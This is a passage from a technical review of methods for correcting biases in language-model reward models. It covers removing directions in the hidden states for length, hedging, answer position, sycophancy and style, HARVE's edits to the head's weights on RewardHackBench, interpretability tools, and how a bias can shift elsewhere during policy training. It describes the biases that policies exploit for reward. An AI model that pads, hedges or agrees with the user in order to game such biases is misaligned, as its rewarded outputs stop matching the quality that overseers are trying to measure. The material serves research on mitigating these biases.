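| OpenAssistant | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI, 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork on Llama, 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork on Qwen, 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork on Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

The OpenAssistant model preferred longer answers. It could not judge the maths and scored long correct answers higher only because they were long. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long than when it was short. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. The padding may also have added mistakes or clutter that deserved a lower score. The edit closed most of the gap for AllenAI's model but little of it for Skywork's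 Llama-based model.

A single correction for length is hard to justify because the bias depends on the kind of text. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), and removing the direction found on maths problems raised all four correlations slightly. This is an improvement only if the models had been giving long answers on RewardBench 2 too little reward. For the OpenAssistant model, the same procedure cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

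Hedging gave the clearest result. When only the correct answer opened with the expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the edit, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

However, the edit also weakened the Skywork model on Llama's preference for direct answers on exam questions it got right. It scored the direct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time before the edit and 65.4% afterwards, whereas Fein and colleagues' own standard is that a correct answer should never score lower for being direct. On questions the model got wrong, the rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%, so the edited model still favoured directness more on questions it got right. But a policy trained on the edited model would sometimes get a higher reward for hedging answers it had high confidence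 in.

A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model scored highest and the model's own accuracy. For the larger Skywork model on Qwen, removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork model on Llama, the same removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it unchanged. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for every model. The directions evidently contained information about confidence as well as a bias, in proportions that varied between models.

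The five models also scored a correct option differently depending on its position in the list of options. On maths questions, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy varied across positions A to D with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the edit cut to 4.3. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the standard deviation barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

### Effects on general quality

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit. It stayed at 70.1% after removing the hedging direction and fell to 69.3% after removing the length direction, removing the position direction or combining the edits. Fein and colleagues report that the edited models were statistically no worse than the originals within a margin of 5 points. That margin is loose because it equals the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Removing the length direction lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's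 model by 1.9 points.

They also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. For general requests, they found a new length direction without labels, by contrasting the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts. After an adjustment for length, the answers picked by four of the edited models won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons with those picked by the original models. The answers picked by AllenAI's edited model won only 46.2%, although its scores depended less on length than before. On maths problems, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, and accuracy for the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

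### Why sycophancy and model style resisted

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. On questions the reward models otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion changed their choice in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then removed the direction in the models' internal representations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. On exam questions, this reduced the rate at which AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced the rate of following the user's correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2%. On maths questions, the rate of following wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

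The sycophancy direction encodes agreement, and the hidden state is much the same whether the model agrees with a mistaken user or a correct one. A classifier trained to tell the two apart from the hidden state scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at telling long answers from short ones, and removing one direction usually lowered its score to near 0.5. Fein and colleagues therefore call length, hedging and position simple biases, and sycophancy and model style complex ones.

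Model style means a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this preference may be justified, since answers that are probable under a good model may also be good. Fein and colleagues argue that one subtraction can't remove the style bias because style is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt.

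Their classifier results support this less clearly than they do for sycophancy. Removing one direction lowered the scores for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, much as it did for position, a supposedly simple bias. Conversely, the smallest Skywork model still scored 0.77 for length after the removal. How simple a bias is seems to be a matter of degree, and it depends on the reward model.

### Editing the head's weights

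HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, leaves the hidden state alone and changes the head. The two edits are the same operation if they use the same direction and strength:

$$w\cdot\big(h-\alpha(p\cdot h)p\big) \;=\; w\cdot h-\alpha(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p) \;=\; \big(w-\alpha(w\cdot p)p\big)\cdot h$$

In the two-entry example, removing (1, 0) from the weights (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the unchanged state (3, 4) again scores 4. The two edits give the same score for any strength and for several directions at once, as long as the head is linear and the edit to the state comes right before it. Changing the weights is more practical because the developer does it once and the edited model runs like any other reward model.

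In their experiments, the two methods differ mainly in how they find directions. HARVE starts from known failures:

1. It runs the reward model on 157 training pairs from RewardHackBench and picks the three or four types of flaw that the model handles worst.
2. For each type, it keeps only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed response above the sound one.
3. It averages the difference between the hidden states, flawed minus sound, to get one direction for each type.
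4. It subtracts from the weights their component in the space these directions span, multiplied by $\alpha$.

Each direction is estimated from about nine pairs on average, and some from only three. The edit multiplies the average score gap on those pairs by exactly $1-\alpha$. If the flawed responses scored 2 points higher on average before the edit, they score the same as the others at $\alpha=1$ and 0.5 points lower at $\alpha=1.25$. Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models, so all the edited models penalise what they used to reward.

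The table averages the results over the eight models. Fine-tuning used the same 157 pairs mixed with 785 ordinary comparisons.

| | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| HARVE | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

HARVE did far better than fine-tuning on the flaws it targeted, although the fine-tuning was light, with a low learning rate and a frozen head. On the other flaws, fine-tuning did slightly better, and HARVE made three of the eight models worse. Nearly half of HARVE's gain on RM-Bench came from RM-Mistral, which improved by 20.7 points. One 3-billion-parameter model's chat score on RM-Bench rose from 31.8 to 64.3, but its maths score fell from 36.2 to 28.9. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't a fully independent test.

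*RewardExplainer* also applied corrective training to two of these models, FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Over the whole RewardHackBench test set, HARVE raised their scores by about 7.0 and 9.4 points, compared with 7.6 and 8.5 for corrective training. HARVE needed no training and about a fifth as many special pairs, but its pairs came from the benchmark itself, whereas the corrective pairs came from ordinary preference data.

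Style alone did not account for the flaws. Liu and colleagues estimated a general style direction from sound responses, both long and short. Removing only this direction lowered the score on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

*BiasReducer* (2026) also edits only the head's weights, to correct for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and can adapt to a new dataset without preference labels. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's internal states and suppresses those linked to style. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard set by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *SteerRM* suppresses features because suppressing activations directly also damages other abilities.

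### Looking inside a reward model

A developer may want to know where in the model a preference comes from before removing anything. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for this. One tool applies the head's weights to the state after every layer, which shows how the score gap between two responses builds up. In a Skywork model with 32 layers, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separate objectives, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through.

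Another tool, attribution, relies on the final state being the sum of what each layer added. Multiplying each contribution by the head's weights divides the score exactly among the layers' components. A third tool, activation patching, tests a component's causal effect on the score. It replaces the component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and measures how much the score changes.

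Attribution and patching disagreed about which components mattered most. On a pair testing helpfulness, attribution gave the Skywork model's last three feed-forward blocks the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Patching those blocks had almost no effect, whereas patching the first block moved the score by 30.3 points. Across all 64 components, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. According to Nadaf, other components can compensate for a late block, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. The correlations come from only one pair for each of three qualities, so they don't show how often the methods disagree.

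This disagreement doesn't affect HARVE's arithmetic, because the head computes the score from the final state. It matters when repairing an earlier layer, since a layer's large contribution to the score doesn't show that changing that layer would fix the bias.

Nadaf also looked for concept directions in the Skywork model. The direction for agreement with the user aligned best with the head's weights, and adding one unit of it raised the score by 1.0. The directions for confidence and hedging also raised the score, by 0.8 and 0.7, even though they are opposites. The examples used to find these directions probably shared some other quality, such as being more fully written, so removing the hedging direction would also remove part of that quality.

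Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what other information the hidden states contain. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on its hidden states to predict ratings for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked high on all six. The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the test, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model.

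A classifier can detect a quality in the state even if the score doesn't use it. In the two-entry example, a model with the weights (0, 1) would record length perfectly in its first entry but ignore it when scoring. Huo and colleagues found that, across ten reward models, classifier accuracy on each quality correlated above 0.8 with how well policies trained on those models did on that quality. But the ten models differed only in the amount of training data and the size of the base model, so the correlation may exist because some models were better at everything.

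They also used the hidden states during policy training. They grouped rated responses into clusters for each quality, and if a new response lay far from every cluster, they treated its reward as unreliable and left it out of training. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting policy, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of responses at random. This method excludes doubtful scores but doesn't correct any bias.

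### What else the edit removes

Removing a direction removes everything that lies along it, and the effect on a policy depends on how the policy's own answers vary. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work this out for a simplified case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution. If an edit removes a weight of $g$ on length, the average of any other feature $j$ changes by:

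$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, j)}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the usual penalty weight in policy training. Hedging takes extra words, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. With $g=1$, $\tau=1$ and a covariance of −0.3 between length and confidence, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.3. If length also has a covariance of +0.3 with true quality, average quality falls by 0.3.

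The covariance depends on the policy, not on the test data. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed dataset, even one computed with the true reward, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes answers worse. A steady RewardBench 2 average after an edit is therefore weak evidence of how the edit will affect training.

They also observed such a shift when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on the Skywork model with a length penalty. As the penalty grew, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, training didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy. Like removing a direction, a length penalty subtracts one feature's contribution from the reward,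 though the two methods aren't the same.

Editing the representation saves time and labels, since a developer can compute a direction from a few hundred templated examples, try several strengths and undo the edit if it does harm. The evidence favours editing for hedging, where the bias was large and the direction well defined, and at partial strength for models whose confidence signal is partly sound, but not for sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction with at least two different starting policies, by best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers. Neither Fein's group nor Liu's trained a policy on an edited model. Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test used one small policy and tracked length, but not confidence or sycophancy.
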